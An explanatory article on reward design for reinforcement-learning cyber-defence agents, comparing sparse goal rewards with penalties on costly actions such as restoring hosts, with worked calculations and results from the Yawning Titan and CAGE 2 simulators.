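# Reward design for costly defensive actions in reinforcement learning: sparse rewards and penalties

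## The defender's decision and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward. In autonomous cyber defence, the environment is a computer network, and the agent does part of the job of the staff who watch for intruders and respond to them. Someone has to write the reward function, which is the rule that turns events on the network into rewards. The agent has no other measure of success, so if the rule is wrong, the agent will tend to defend the network badly.

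In this work, the defender must often decide whether to restore a host (a computer on a company network, also called a node) that shows signs of an intruder, though the signs may be a false alarm. Restoring a host means wiping it and returning it to a known good state. This removes the intruder, but the host's users lose access to it for a while. Waiting avoids that interruption, but if the alarm is real, it gives the intruder time to reach the next machine. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) presents a formal model of one such defence task, in which the defender has the conflicting objectives of keeping services running for clients and keeping the cost of attacks down.

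A costly defensive action is a protective step that itself causes harm or expense. Examples are restoring a host, cutting it off from the network, and placing a decoy, which is a fake service meant to catch or delay an attacker. The designer can subtract a fixed number of points each time the agent takes such an action. Alternatively, the designer can reward a clean network, set no penalty for restoring, and let the agent learn when restoring helps.

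### States, policies and returns

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists, sets out the usual formalism, a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), a set of possible rewards R and a discount factor γ. The state is a full description of the network at one moment, including which hosts the attacker controls. At each step, the agent picks an action, the network moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

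No real defender sees the full state. Hicks and colleagues point out that the hard disk of a single workstation may hold a terabyte of it. The agent gets an observation instead, such as one bit per host that shows whether monitoring has flagged a compromise. The partially observable version of the model (POMDP) therefore adds a set of possible observations and a rule for how likely each one is. The restore decision is uncertain because a compromised host and a healthy one can produce the same observation, so the agent has to pick an action that does well on average over the states that could have produced it.

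The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The sum of rewards usually stops at the end of an episode, which is one complete run of attack and defence. Most of the direct evidence on costly defensive actions comes from *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), which uses a discount factor γ of 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps. With this γ, a reward ten steps later counts for about 90% of its full value, and one a hundred steps later for about 37%. The agent therefore has reason to accept a loss now if it prevents a series of losses later.

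A value function predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. In these terms, deciding whether to restore the suspicious host means comparing Q for restoring with Q for the best alternative. A penalty on restoring directly lowers Q for restoring. Without the penalty, the two Q values differ only because of what happens to the network afterwards.

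### How PPO and DQN learn from rewards

Computer networks have far too many states for a table of values, so the agents discussed here use neural networks to approximate the policy or the value function. Nearly all of these agents use one of two algorithms.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm then compares the return that followed each action with the return its value function had predicted. It makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and those that did worse less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on these changes. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, PPO clips the update so that the same batch of experience gives no incentive to move it further. Bates and colleagues used a proportion of 20% in their experiments.

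A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After a step that yields reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate slightly towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. DQN stores past steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes acts at random to explore. In the experiments just mentioned, its actions were entirely random at first, and by the end one in two hundred was random.

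Bates and colleagues trained agents with PPO and repeated much of the work with DQN to check that their findings did not depend on one algorithm. Hicks and colleagues think the main difficulty in this field is turning a defence problem into a well-posed learning task, rather than the choice of algorithm. Designing the reward is a large part of that work.

### Yawning Titan

Because agents learn from their mistakes, researchers train attacking and defending agents in a cyber gym, a simulated computer network where those mistakes do no harm. By convention, the defender is called the blue agent and the attacker the red agent.

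Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced Yawning Titan, a gym that the UK government developed. It represents the network as a graph, with hosts as nodes and connections as lines between them. Its developers deliberately left out the operating systems, hardware, user accounts and passwords that more detailed simulators include. Each node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, a flag for whether the defender has isolated it, and a true compromise status. A separate status records what the blue agent can see, so that an experimenter can simulate imperfect detection. In an ordinary attack, the red agent's skill RS and the node's vulnerability give an attack score:

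attack score = 100 × RS² / (RS + 1 − vulnerability)

The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the attack succeeds if the score is at least that large.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis simplified this for their experiments. They arranged the nodes in a line, in networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, with one fixed entry point for the attacker, which can spread only from a node it already controls. They set every vulnerability to 1, which reduces the formula to 100 × RS and means that an attacker with full skill never fails. The red agent's attacks always succeed, and it follows a fixed strategy of attacking in 90% of steps and doing nothing in the other 10%.

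In the basic action set, the blue agent can only scan the network or restore a node. The extended set adds a decoy, modelled on the "canary" that real defenders plant to detect and slow intruders. The agent takes one action per step, and the experimenters varied whether it moved before or after the attacker.

Yawning Titan does not simulate users or their work, so restoring a computer uses the agent's turn but disrupts nobody. Any further penalty has to come from the reward function. The simulation therefore allows a clean comparison of rewards but is poorly suited to measuring disruption.

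### CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE

The other simulator began as a public competition. CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, and Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describe its second challenge, CAGE 2. The blue agent defends a small network that supports a factory. There are 13 hosts in three subnets, with firewalls between them:

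- The user subnet has five ordinary hosts.
- The enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine.
- The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run.

The red agent starts each episode with full control of one user host, called User0, and the blue agent can never remove it from that host. The red agent's target is the operational server. To reach it, the red agent must discover the hosts in a subnet, scan one for services, exploit a weakness in it, and then escalate its privileges to root access, which is complete control of the machine. Once it controls the operational server, it can take the Impact action and disrupt the factory's work.

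Because attackers gain access to a host in stages, the defender has two ways of cleaning it. Remove evicts an attacker who has exploited the host but fails once the attacker has root access. Restore works in either case. Kiely and colleagues call Restore the "costly" action, and the competition's standard reward penalises it but not Remove. The agent can also do nothing (Sleep), look over the whole network (Monitor), examine one host closely (Analyse), or plant one of eight kinds of decoy. Eleven of these action types need a target, which makes 143 actions across 13 hosts, and Sleep and Monitor bring the total to 145.

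The blue agent sees a string of 52 bits, four for each host. A developers' guide, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, describes how reliable these bits are. The attacker's scans always show up, and its exploits show up with a probability of 95%, apart from a few kinds that are always visible. After a Remove, the bits record that the agent tried it but not whether it worked. Analyse settles the question for one host with certainty, but it takes a turn. The scenario also includes a "green" agent that simulates ordinary users, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that its activity produces false positives. The agent in CAGE 2 therefore faces a dilemma close to that of the suspicious host.

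The competition supplied three scripted red agents. B-line knows the network layout and takes the shortest path, from a user host to one of two enterprise servers, then to a third enterprise server, and then to the operational server. Meander explores each subnet thoroughly before it moves to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no attack. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis trained their agents against B-line only.

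They also used a rewritten version of the simulator. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) reported bugs in the original that could distort what an agent learned. The code mistook one decoy for another, only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and the observations sometimes missed an intrusion. Their replacement, MiniCAGE, is simpler and runs up to about a thousand times faster when many copies run in parallel. To check that it behaved like CAGE 2, Emerson's team played three scripted defenders against two scripted attackers in both versions, for 500 episodes per pairing, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two versions agree in ordinary play, but weaker evidence that they agree in unusual situations, which learning agents are more likely to find than scripted ones.

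MiniCAGE differs from CAGE 2 in one way that matters for costly actions. Emerson and colleagues merged the decoys into a single action per host, which automatically deploys the strongest decoy available. If nothing else changed, that would leave 54 actions instead of 145, although Bates and colleagues describe the two action spaces as identical. The discrepancy hardly matters for comparing rewards within MiniCAGE, since every agent there had the same actions to choose from.

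### Five reward functions

A sparse reward is nonzero in only a few states, here those where the defender has met the goal or completely lost. A dense reward varies with most states or actions, usually because the designer has added up many penalties and incentives. An action penalty is a fixed negative reward the agent receives each time it takes a given action, whatever the result. Dense rewards often include action penalties, but they don't have to.

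In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compared two sparse rewards with a plain dense one in Yawning Titan. Their 2026 paper expanded the set to five and added MiniCAGE.

| Reward function | Yawning Titan, per step | CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive (SP) | +1 if no node is compromised, otherwise 0 | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet, otherwise 0 |
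| Sparse negative (SN) | −1 if every node is compromised, otherwise 0 | −1 if the attacker impacts the operational server, otherwise 0 |
| Sparse positive-negative (SPN) | +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if every node is, otherwise 0 | +1 and −1 under the same conditions as SP and SN, otherwise 0 |
| Dense negative (DN) | −1 for each compromised node | Not used |
| Complex dense negative (CDN) | −1 for each compromised node, plus action penalties | The default CAGE 2 reward: penalties for hosts under the attacker's root access, for each Restore, and for Impact on the operational server |

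Suppose the attacker holds three nodes of a ten-node line in Yawning Titan at the end of a step. SP, SN and SPN all give 0, and DN gives −3. CDN also gives −3, minus a small penalty if the agent has just restored a node or placed a decoy. Scanning carries no penalty. If the agent clears all three nodes, SP and SPN give +1 and DN gives 0. CDN also gives 0, minus the penalty if the agent's latest action carried one.

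In the table's CAGE 2 entry, "no node is compromised" presumably excludes User0, because the attacker is always present on that machine and the agent could otherwise never earn the reward. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis built the Yawning Titan version of CDN as a simplified, charitable version of the rewards included in several popular gyms. They dropped the terms for actions that their experiments did not use and chose the decoy penalty themselves, reasoning that a decoy disturbs one service while a restore takes down the whole node.

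"Sparse" describes how few states give a nonzero reward, not how often the agent receives one. A ten-node network has 1,024 possible configurations if we record only which nodes are compromised. SP is nonzero in one of them, SPN in two and DN in 1,023. An agent that keeps the network clean stays in the one configuration where SP is nonzero, so it receives +1 at every step. The label also means less in small networks. With two nodes, SPN gives a reward or penalty in two of the four configurations.

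A sparse reward can also be negative, as SN is. To separate sparsity from sign, Bates and colleagues built two further rewards for Yawning Titan. One subtracts 1 from SP in every state, so that a clean network gives 0 and any other state gives −1. The other adds the number of nodes to DN, so that the agent earns +1 for each node still clean. The shifted SP is nonzero in almost every state, which makes it dense by the letter of the definition, yet like SP it only distinguishes a clean network from everything else. The shift preserves the small number of distinctions the reward makes, which is the property at issue when Bates and colleagues compare sparse rewards with dense ones.

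### Whether the reward must include the cost

If restoring a host is costly in the world, does the reward function have to contain that cost?

Researchers commonly assume that the reward should penalize defensive actions, because otherwise an agent might restore nodes constantly. Andrew and colleagues let their blue agent restore and isolate nodes, but penalized both actions "to avoid trivial solutions", such as protecting the network by disconnecting every machine on it. Hicks and colleagues describe the typical reward in the field as a set of penalties for compromised hosts and for restoring them, sometimes with a small bonus for taking no action.

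SP, SN and SPN do not penalise the defender for restoring hosts. Under SP, two defenders that keep a network clean for a whole episode earn the same return, even if one causes more disruption by restoring twice as many hosts. If agents trained on SP still restore hosts sparingly, the most likely reason is that restoring a healthy host uses a step in which the agent could have done something useful. The strength of this incentive depends on the attacker, the size of the network and the other actions available.

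Two questions about an agent trained without an action penalty are how often it uses the costly action compared with an agent trained with the penalty, and whether it uses the action on the hosts where an interruption does the least harm. The answers can differ because the agent gives up the same amount by using a turn on any host, while an interruption may harm users much more on some hosts than on others.

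## How an action penalty sets the price of acting

When a reward function penalizes restoring a host, a restore raises the agent's return only if it prevents losses larger than the penalty. Whether a penalty of 1 is high or low therefore depends on the other numbers in the function, especially how much the agent loses by leaving the host compromised. An exchange rate is the trade-off that a reward function implies between two things. If the function subtracts 1 point for each restore and 0.1 points for each step that a host stays compromised, the exchange rate is one restore for ten steps of compromise.

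### One host and a returning attacker

A single-host network is enough to show how the exchange rate determines when restoring the host is worthwhile. The calculation below is a simplified illustration, not a published result.

At each step when the host is clean, the attacker has probability p of compromising it by the next step. The defender loses d points for each step the host is compromised. Restoring the host carries a penalty of k points, which replaces that step's loss of d, and the host starts the next step clean. The defender can see whether the host is compromised. As before, the discount factor γ shrinks later losses.

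If the defender never restores a compromised host, it loses d in every step from then on. The discounted total is

d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

Now suppose the defender restores the host every time. Write C₁ for the expected total loss starting from a compromised host, and C₀ for the loss starting from a clean one:

C₁ = k + γC₀

C₀ = γ[(1 − p)C₀ + pC₁]

The first equation adds the price of one restore to the future losses of a clean host. In the second, a clean host costs nothing now and is either still clean or newly compromised in the next step. Solving the second equation gives C₀ = γpC₁ / (1 − γ + γp), and substituting that into the first gives

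C₁ = k(1 − γ + γp) / [(1 − γ)(1 + γp)]

Restoring pays when this is less than d / (1 − γ), which simplifies to

k/d < (1 + γp) / (1 − γ + γp)

With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 10.1 when p is 0.1 and about 2.1 when p is 0.9. So cleaning a host is worth a penalty of up to about ten steps' damage if the attacker retakes it about once in ten steps, but only about two steps' damage if the attacker nearly always retakes it immediately. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1 + 1/p, because a restore prevents the damage of the step in which it happens and is followed by an average of 1/p clean steps before the next break-in.

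Even when p is 1, the limit is 1.99, so restoring this host is always worthwhile if the penalty is less than about twice the damage per step, however persistent the attacker is. With a larger penalty, whether restoring it is worthwhile depends on p, which the designer may not know.

The discount factor also affects the limit, although it is a training setting and not part of the reward function. With p at 0.1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the limit from 10.1 to 5.7. Two agents trained on the same reward could therefore have different best policies if one discounts the future more.

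### The prices in CAGE 2

*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes the default reward in CAGE 2, which weights hosts by their importance to the business. The agent also loses a point each time it restores a host, because restoring disrupts the host's legitimate users.

| Event in CAGE 2 | Reward | How much of it equals one restore |
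|---|---|---|
| Attacker has root access to a user host or an operational host | −0.1 per step | Ten steps |
| Attacker has root access to an enterprise server or the operational server | −1 per step | One step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server (Impact) | −10 each time | A tenth of one Impact |
| Defender restores any host | −1 each time | |

For a user host, k/d is 10. With γ = 0.99 and that host considered alone, restoring it is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.10. For an enterprise server, k/d is 1, so restoring is always worthwhile. The same 1-point penalty therefore discourages restoring more in the user subnet than in the enterprise subnet.

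The attacker's access level also affects how much reward the defender loses by acting. Until the attacker gains root access, the defender loses no reward from the attacker's presence or from using Remove, so the reward favours a defender that catches intrusions early.

The one-host calculation leaves out that attackers use user hosts to move further into the network. A compromised user host can therefore reduce the defender's return by far more than 0.1 per step, and an agent that maximises its return takes these later losses into account.

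The missing damage doesn't have to be large. Suppose the attacker retakes a user host with probability 0.9. Restoring the host is then worthwhile if the total damage per step is above 1/2.1, or about 0.48. The direct penalty accounts for 0.1 of that, so the consequences have to add the other 0.38. An Impact carries a penalty of 10, so a 4% chance per step that the user host leads to one Impact would be enough.

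The damage from a foothold on a user host depends on the rest of the defence, though. If the defender reliably cleans each enterprise server as soon as the attacker reaches it, the foothold leads to extra enterprise restores at 1 point each, but seldom to an Impact. Restoring the user host is then worthwhile only if the attacker has at least a 38% chance per step of breaking into an enterprise server. An agent that has already learned to defend the enterprise subnet may therefore gain little from restoring user hosts, even if defending the user subnet from the start would have worked better. This may be why agents trained on the default reward used most of their restores on enterprise hosts.

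Restoring user hosts also has a limited effect, because the attacker always keeps User0 and can keep attacking the other user hosts from there. This may raise p well above 0.10 for those hosts.

### Four possible biases in the CAGE 2 reward

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues list four features of this reward that could bias an agent. A reward can go wrong because the policy with the highest return is one the designer doesn't want, or because that policy is the right one but is hard to find when immediate rewards poorly predict what comes later. Sorting the four features into these two groups, which Bates and colleagues don't do, shows which of them a better learning algorithm could overcome.

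All compromised hosts in the user subnet carry the same penalty, although they have different vulnerabilities and so differ in what is likely to happen next. The same is true of hosts in the enterprise subnet. This need not change the best policy, because the return already includes what happens next, but it does make learning harder, since the agent has to work out from delayed losses which hosts matter more. Equal penalties would change the best policy if some hosts were worth more to the organisation in themselves.

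**The operational server carries the same penalty as an enterprise server.** The defender loses 1 point per step while an attacker has root access on either one, even though an attacker on the operational server can disrupt the factory almost at once. The best policy accounts for this danger through the 10-point penalty for Impact, which still counts for 98% of its value two steps ahead when γ is 0.99. The equal penalties matter mainly early in training, before the agent has learned that root access on the operational server can lead to the larger loss.

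The default reward gives a penalty of only 0.1 per step for a compromised operational host, the same as for a user host, although the operational host is closer to the operational server. This low penalty has little effect against the B-line attacker, which reaches the server from the enterprise subnet. Bates and colleagues argue that the default reward would generalise poorly to an attacker that does go through the operational hosts, while a sparse reward would need no revision. But an agent can't learn about a route that its training attacker never uses, whatever the reward. If the agent did train against an attacker that used this route, the penalty for Impact would still favour the right policy, so the low host penalty mainly makes that policy harder to learn.

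One restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of a compromised user host, and this changes the best policy. In the one-host calculation, for some values of p, the agent should restore the host if the penalty is 0.5 and leave it alone if the penalty is 1. The penalty also makes learning harder, because the agent loses a full point immediately for a benefit that arrives later and mostly elsewhere in the network. Whether the penalty is an erroneous bias depends on how much disruption a restore causes. If wiping someone's computer really is as bad as ten steps of an intruder on it, the penalty is correct. Bates and colleagues show that the size of the penalty has consequences, but they have no measurement of disruption to compare it with.

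The first three need qualifying for the last few steps of an episode. Harm after the episode ends doesn't count, so the immediate penalties are nearly all that matters in those steps, and setting them too high or too low can change the best policy there.

Some evidence suggests that the default reward is hard to learn from. Bates and colleagues scored their MiniCAGE agents on the default reward, including those trained on sparse rewards.

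| Trained on | Mean score per step | Median score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default CAGE 2 reward (CDN) | −0.99 | −1.09 |
| Sparse positive-negative (SPN) | −1.01 | −0.96 |
| Sparse positive (SP) | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| Sparse negative (SN) | −2.25 | −2.04 |

Agents trained on the default reward have the best mean score on it, as they would if training worked perfectly, but SPN agents come within 0.02 of them. Both SP and SPN agents have better medians, so they usually did better on a score that penalizes restores even though they were trained without that penalty. The default-trained agents keep their narrow lead on the mean because the sparsely trained agents were more likely to let the attacker disrupt the operational server, a rare failure with a large penalty.

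Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for those failures. The agents trained with sparse rewards may not have explored enough, which better training settings might fix. Alternatively, the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near its target. In that case, the policy that maximizes the reward would not keep the whole network clean, and Bates and colleagues consider such a policy untenable for a real network. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

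### Yawning Titan's original prices

Bates and colleagues summarise part of Yawning Titan's original reward function. The right-hand column below adds the half point that the agent gives up by acting.

| Action | Reward | Cost compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 | 10.5 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | 8.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 | 1.5 |
| Make a node safe | −0.5 | 1 |
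| Scan the network | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 | 0 |

The large penalty for isolation fits the worry, described earlier, that an agent might protect the network by disconnecting everything. The nominal penalty for one isolation equals that for ten restores. But an agent also loses the idle bonus each time it acts, so one isolation is effectively equivalent to seven restores. A small bonus for inaction can thus change the relative penalties for other actions, even though it applies only when the agent does nothing.

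The penalty for isolating a node is also 10 points whether the isolation lasts one step or ninety, because there is no further penalty for leaving the node disconnected or for reconnecting it. Action penalties generally have this weakness because they apply to the decision to act, while much of the harm may depend on how long the disruption continues.

The agent loses 1 point per step for each compromised node, but only when more than 30% of the network is compromised. In a ten-node network, it loses nothing when three nodes are compromised and 4 points per step when four are. Restoring one of the four therefore saves 4 points per step, while restoring any of the remaining three saves nothing immediately. Restoring those three may still be worthwhile to stop the attacker spreading, but an agent that can hold the attacker to three nodes has little reason to do so.

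The agent also gains four times any reduction in a node's vulnerability score, minus 0.5 for the action. Lowering a score from 1 to 0.5 earns 2 points before that penalty, whether or not an attacker ever targets the node. Other terms and conditions in the full function could reduce these effects, but Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and find no clear justification for their sizes.

In CDN, the simplified version they used in their own experiments, a restore loses the agent 0.5 points, a decoy loses it 0.25, and every compromised node loses it 1 point per step from the first. This makes k/d equal to 0.5, far below the limit of 1.99 that holds even when the attacker always returns. The penalty can discourage needless restores and tip the agent towards decoys, but in the one-host model cleaning a compromised node is always worth the penalty. Results for CDN in Yawning Titan are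 therefore evidence about the effects of a mild action penalty, but not of a steep one.

### When the alarm may be false

So far the defender has known whether the host was compromised. When detection is uncertain, the penalty also determines how sure the defender must be before it acts, because restoring a healthy host incurs the same penalty as restoring a compromised one.

Suppose the agent has only one chance to restore a suspicious host. Restoring it prevents S points of later damage if the host is compromised and achieves nothing if it is healthy. If b is the probability of a compromise and k is the penalty for acting, the agent should restore the host when bS is greater than k, or equivalently when b is above k/S. With S at 4 and k at 1, the agent should act once the probability of a compromise exceeds 25%. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 50%.

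Real defenders can wait and collect more evidence, which makes the problem harder. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, treat it as a question of when to stop. Their defender runs a service that clients reach through a gateway, and an attacker may enter through the same gateway. At each step, the defender sees counts of severe alerts, warning alerts and login attempts, then either continues or blocks all outside access, which ends any intrusion but also the service.

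The defender's belief b is the probability that an intrusion is under way, given everything it has seen. Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy is to block the gateway when b is at least a threshold α and to continue otherwise. The expected reward for blocking is a straight line in b, and the best achievable value is a convex function of b, which means it never bends downwards. The beliefs at which blocking is best therefore form a single interval. The defender should block when b is 1, so the interval runs from α to 1.

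The threshold depends on the rewards. In Hammar and Stadler's model, the defender earns 10 points for each step of service and loses 100 for each step under intrusion. Blocking earns 100 points during an intrusion and loses 100 before one. An intrusion starts with probability 0.2 per step. For a small example with one kind of alert, they computed a threshold of about 0.357.

A shorter calculation, which is not in their paper, gives the same number and shows where it comes from. Compare blocking now with blocking one step later. Waiting earns 10 points of service but loses 100b in expected damage. It also gives a chance of 0.2(1 − b) that an intrusion begins in the meantime, in which case blocking earns 100 instead of losing 100, a difference of 200. The two options are equally good when

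10 − 100b + 0.2(1 − b) × 200 = 0

which gives b = 50/140, or 0.357. In this example, a belief that has passed the threshold stays above it after the next observation, so looking one step ahead is enough. If we raise the loss for blocking too early from 100 to 300 points, the threshold becomes 0.5. If we instead raise the value of service from 10 to 50 points per step, it becomes 0.64. The evidence hasn't changed in either case, but a defender with more to lose from a false alarm should demand more of it.

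Hammar and Stadler then trained agents with PPO on a simulation based on measurements from an emulated network of 31 components. The agents received only running totals of alerts and login attempts, not the belief b, but they still learned something close to a threshold. They blocked the gateway with high probability once total alerts passed about 130. A simple rule that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80% of episodes.

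A defender usually has milder options than cutting off every client. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), the defender can take up to three actions in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block the network addresses that have raised alerts, and block the gateway. The best policy has a separate threshold for each number of actions remaining, and the thresholds don't fall as the actions run out. The defender should need at least as strong a belief that there is an intrusion to block the gateway as to revoke certificates.

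For several actions, this result assumes that, roughly, a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler judged this assumption reasonable based on their measurements. In both simulation and the emulated network, the trained policies came close to the performance of an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion began, although each evaluation in the emulated network used only five episodes.

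The paper's stated limitations are that its attacker follows a fixed plan and its defender learns when to act but not which action to take. In CAGE 2, the agent must make both decisions across 13 hosts, and its belief is no longer a single number. The proofs therefore don't guarantee a simple threshold for each host. The penalty still affects the decision in the same way, because a larger penalty for restoring requires more expected benefit from each restore.

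### Why charge for disruption at all

Action penalties are easy to set wrongly, but the purpose of the defence is a reason to include them. Hicks and colleagues describe the goal as minimising disruption by attackers while keeping the network running normally for everyone else. They warn that an agent trained without simulated users may defend successfully and still disrupt a good deal of legitimate traffic.

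A reward that leaves out disruption gives the agent no direct reason to avoid it. If we set k to zero in the one-host example, any amount of damage justifies restoring the host. In the now-or-never version, the required certainty also falls to zero, so any suspicion is enough. The agent may still limit restores because each one uses up a turn, but that limit is unrelated to the harm to users. A designer who would accept slightly more compromise in return for far fewer interruptions needs to include both in the reward or in another part of the training objective.

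A penalty on restoring accounts only roughly for the disruption that the reward otherwise leaves out. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for restoring any host, so the penalty is the same for taking down the operational server as for interrupting one office worker. Hicks and colleagues use a user host and an operational server as their example of different things that a reward can accidentally treat as equal. The penalty discourages restoring in general but doesn't direct the agent towards the hosts where an interruption does least harm.

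The second Hammar and Stadler model instead penalizes defensive actions through lost service. The defender earns 1 point for each step in which it maintains the service, and a step spent on a defensive action earns no service point. Blocking the gateway ends the episode, so the defender earns no further service points. The penalty therefore grows with the length of the interruption. This approach requires a simulation that models a service. Yawning Titan doesn't, so a designer using it has to invent a penalty.

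A made-up penalty does less harm when it is small. In the one-host model, any penalty up to about twice the damage per step still lets the agent clean a visibly compromised host, while discouraging it from restoring hosts on weak evidence. A larger penalty may be right if disruption is severe, but then the best policy depends on how often the attacker returns and how far it can spread. A designer who misjudges either may train an agent to leave intruders where they are.

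## How a sparse goal reward teaches when to act

Under the sparse positive reward (SP), the agent earns +1 for each step that ends with a clean network. Restoring a host carries no penalty, so the agent can learn when to restore only from how its actions affect that +1.

### From default rewards to a policy

In Yawning Titan's standard order, the attacker moves first in each step and the defender second. Every episode starts with a clean network, and the attacker does nothing in one step out of ten, so even an agent that acts at random occasionally receives +1 by default. When the attacker does attack, it compromises the entry node. If the agent then scans, the node is still compromised at the end of the step and the reward is 0, but if it restores the node, the network ends the step clean and the reward is +1.

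Early in training, PPO's value function predicts very little reward, so a restore that brings back the +1 earns more than predicted, and PPO makes that action more probable. As the agent restores the right node more often, a clean network usually leads to a run of rewards, so the value function's estimate rises for a clean network and stays lower for a compromised one. This difference lets the agent learn from consequences that arrive several steps later.

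A single lapse loses the agent much more than one reward. The attacker takes at most one node per step and the defender clears at most one, so a defender who is one node behind can catch up only when the attacker is idle, which takes ten steps on average.

A short calculation, again an illustration and not a published result, puts a number on this. Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes in a given step, and suppose the agent plays perfectly apart from one wasted step. If we ignore the end of the episode, a clean network is worth V₀ = 1 / (1 − γ), the discounted value of a +1 in every step. Write V₁ for the value of a network with one compromised node. If the attacker is idle, the agent clears the node, collects +1 and continues from a clean network, which is worth 1 + γV₀, or simply V₀. If the attacker strikes, the new intrusion cancels out the restore, and the agent gets nothing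 and faces the same position in the next step. So

V₁ = (1 − q)V₀ + qγV₁

An agent that wastes its turn on a clean network faces the same two possibilities, so its expected return is also V₁. The loss from the wasted turn is

V₀ − V₁ = q / (1 − γq)

With q at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, this comes to about 8.3. If the agent scans once when it should have restored, its return falls by about the same amount as losing eight immediate rewards.

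Although SP rewards only one configuration of the network, the agents that Bates and colleagues trained on it in the standard order averaged 100.0 points in 100 steps, the maximum. Bates and colleagues' 2025 training curves for a small, five-node network also show that agents trained on SP improved faster than those trained on SN or the dense reward DN.

### How an action without a penalty gets a price

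When an agent can take only one action per step, each action has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best action the agent could have taken instead.

Suppose the defender moves first and can place decoys. A decoy placed before the attack can stop it, so the network ends the step clean. If the agent instead restores a healthy node, it leaves the entry node open, and the attacker takes it 90% of the time. The agent then has to restore the node and wait until the attacker is idle before it can go back to placing decoys. If a decoy always stops an attack in the same step and does nothing afterwards, the calculation is the same as before, and the agent loses about 8.3 points by restoring a healthy node.

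With the same reward function, the loss of 8.3 here comes from restoring needlessly, whereas in the standard order it came from failing to restore. Accordingly, when the SP agents trained by Bates and colleagues moved first and could use decoys, they placed a decoy in 99.4 steps out of 100 and restored a node in 0.6, on average across the five network sizes.

The loss from a wasted step also depends on how often the attacker strikes. It is about 1 point if the attacker strikes in half of all steps, and about 0.11 if it strikes in one step out of ten. The designer doesn't have to estimate the attack rate, as someone choosing a fixed penalty would, because the agent learns it from experience. But the agent learns the rate of the attacker it trained against. If that attacker struck often, the agent may keep defending just as often on a network that intruders seldom reach.

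Unnecessary actions can also be harmless. In the standard order, SP agents restored a node in all 100 steps of an episode. The agent acts on what it observed at the end of the previous step, so it cannot tell whether the attacker is about to strike. In about ten steps per episode the attacker was idle and the restore achieved nothing, but no other action would have helped either. Even the best possible defence in this order leaves one node briefly compromised in 90% of steps, with or without decoys, so the agent loses nothing by restoring every time.

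More generally, if the agent has no better use for a step, SP does not discourage it from taking an unnecessary defensive action. If the attacker never strikes, q is zero, and an agent that wipes a healthy machine at every step gets the same reward as one that leaves the network alone. Chance then determines which of these policies training produces.

Restoring the entry node 100 times in 100 steps would make a real computer unusable, yet SP gives this policy the maximum reward. More training can't correct this, but the designer could change the condition for the +1, for example by requiring that the network be clean and its services available.

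### The fading signal of SN

Under the sparse negative reward (SN), a Yawning Titan agent loses a point for each step that ends with every node compromised. In an undefended network of 50 nodes, an attacker that strikes in 90% of steps needs about 56 steps to compromise every node, so the agent loses a point in each of the last 44 or so. The attacker makes about 90 successful attacks in an episode. If the agent clears a little over 40 compromised nodes in that time, the attacker never holds all 50 at once, and the agent finishes with 0, the highest return SN allows.

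Once the agent consistently prevents complete compromise, the reward gives it nothing more to learn from, because an episode that ends with 49 compromised nodes earns as much as one that ends with none. Bates and colleagues describe this as a signal that weakens as the defence improves, since the network is completely compromised less and less often. In the standard order with decoys available, their SN agents had an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though an average of 9.3 nodes were compromised, about half of the average network's 17.4 nodes.

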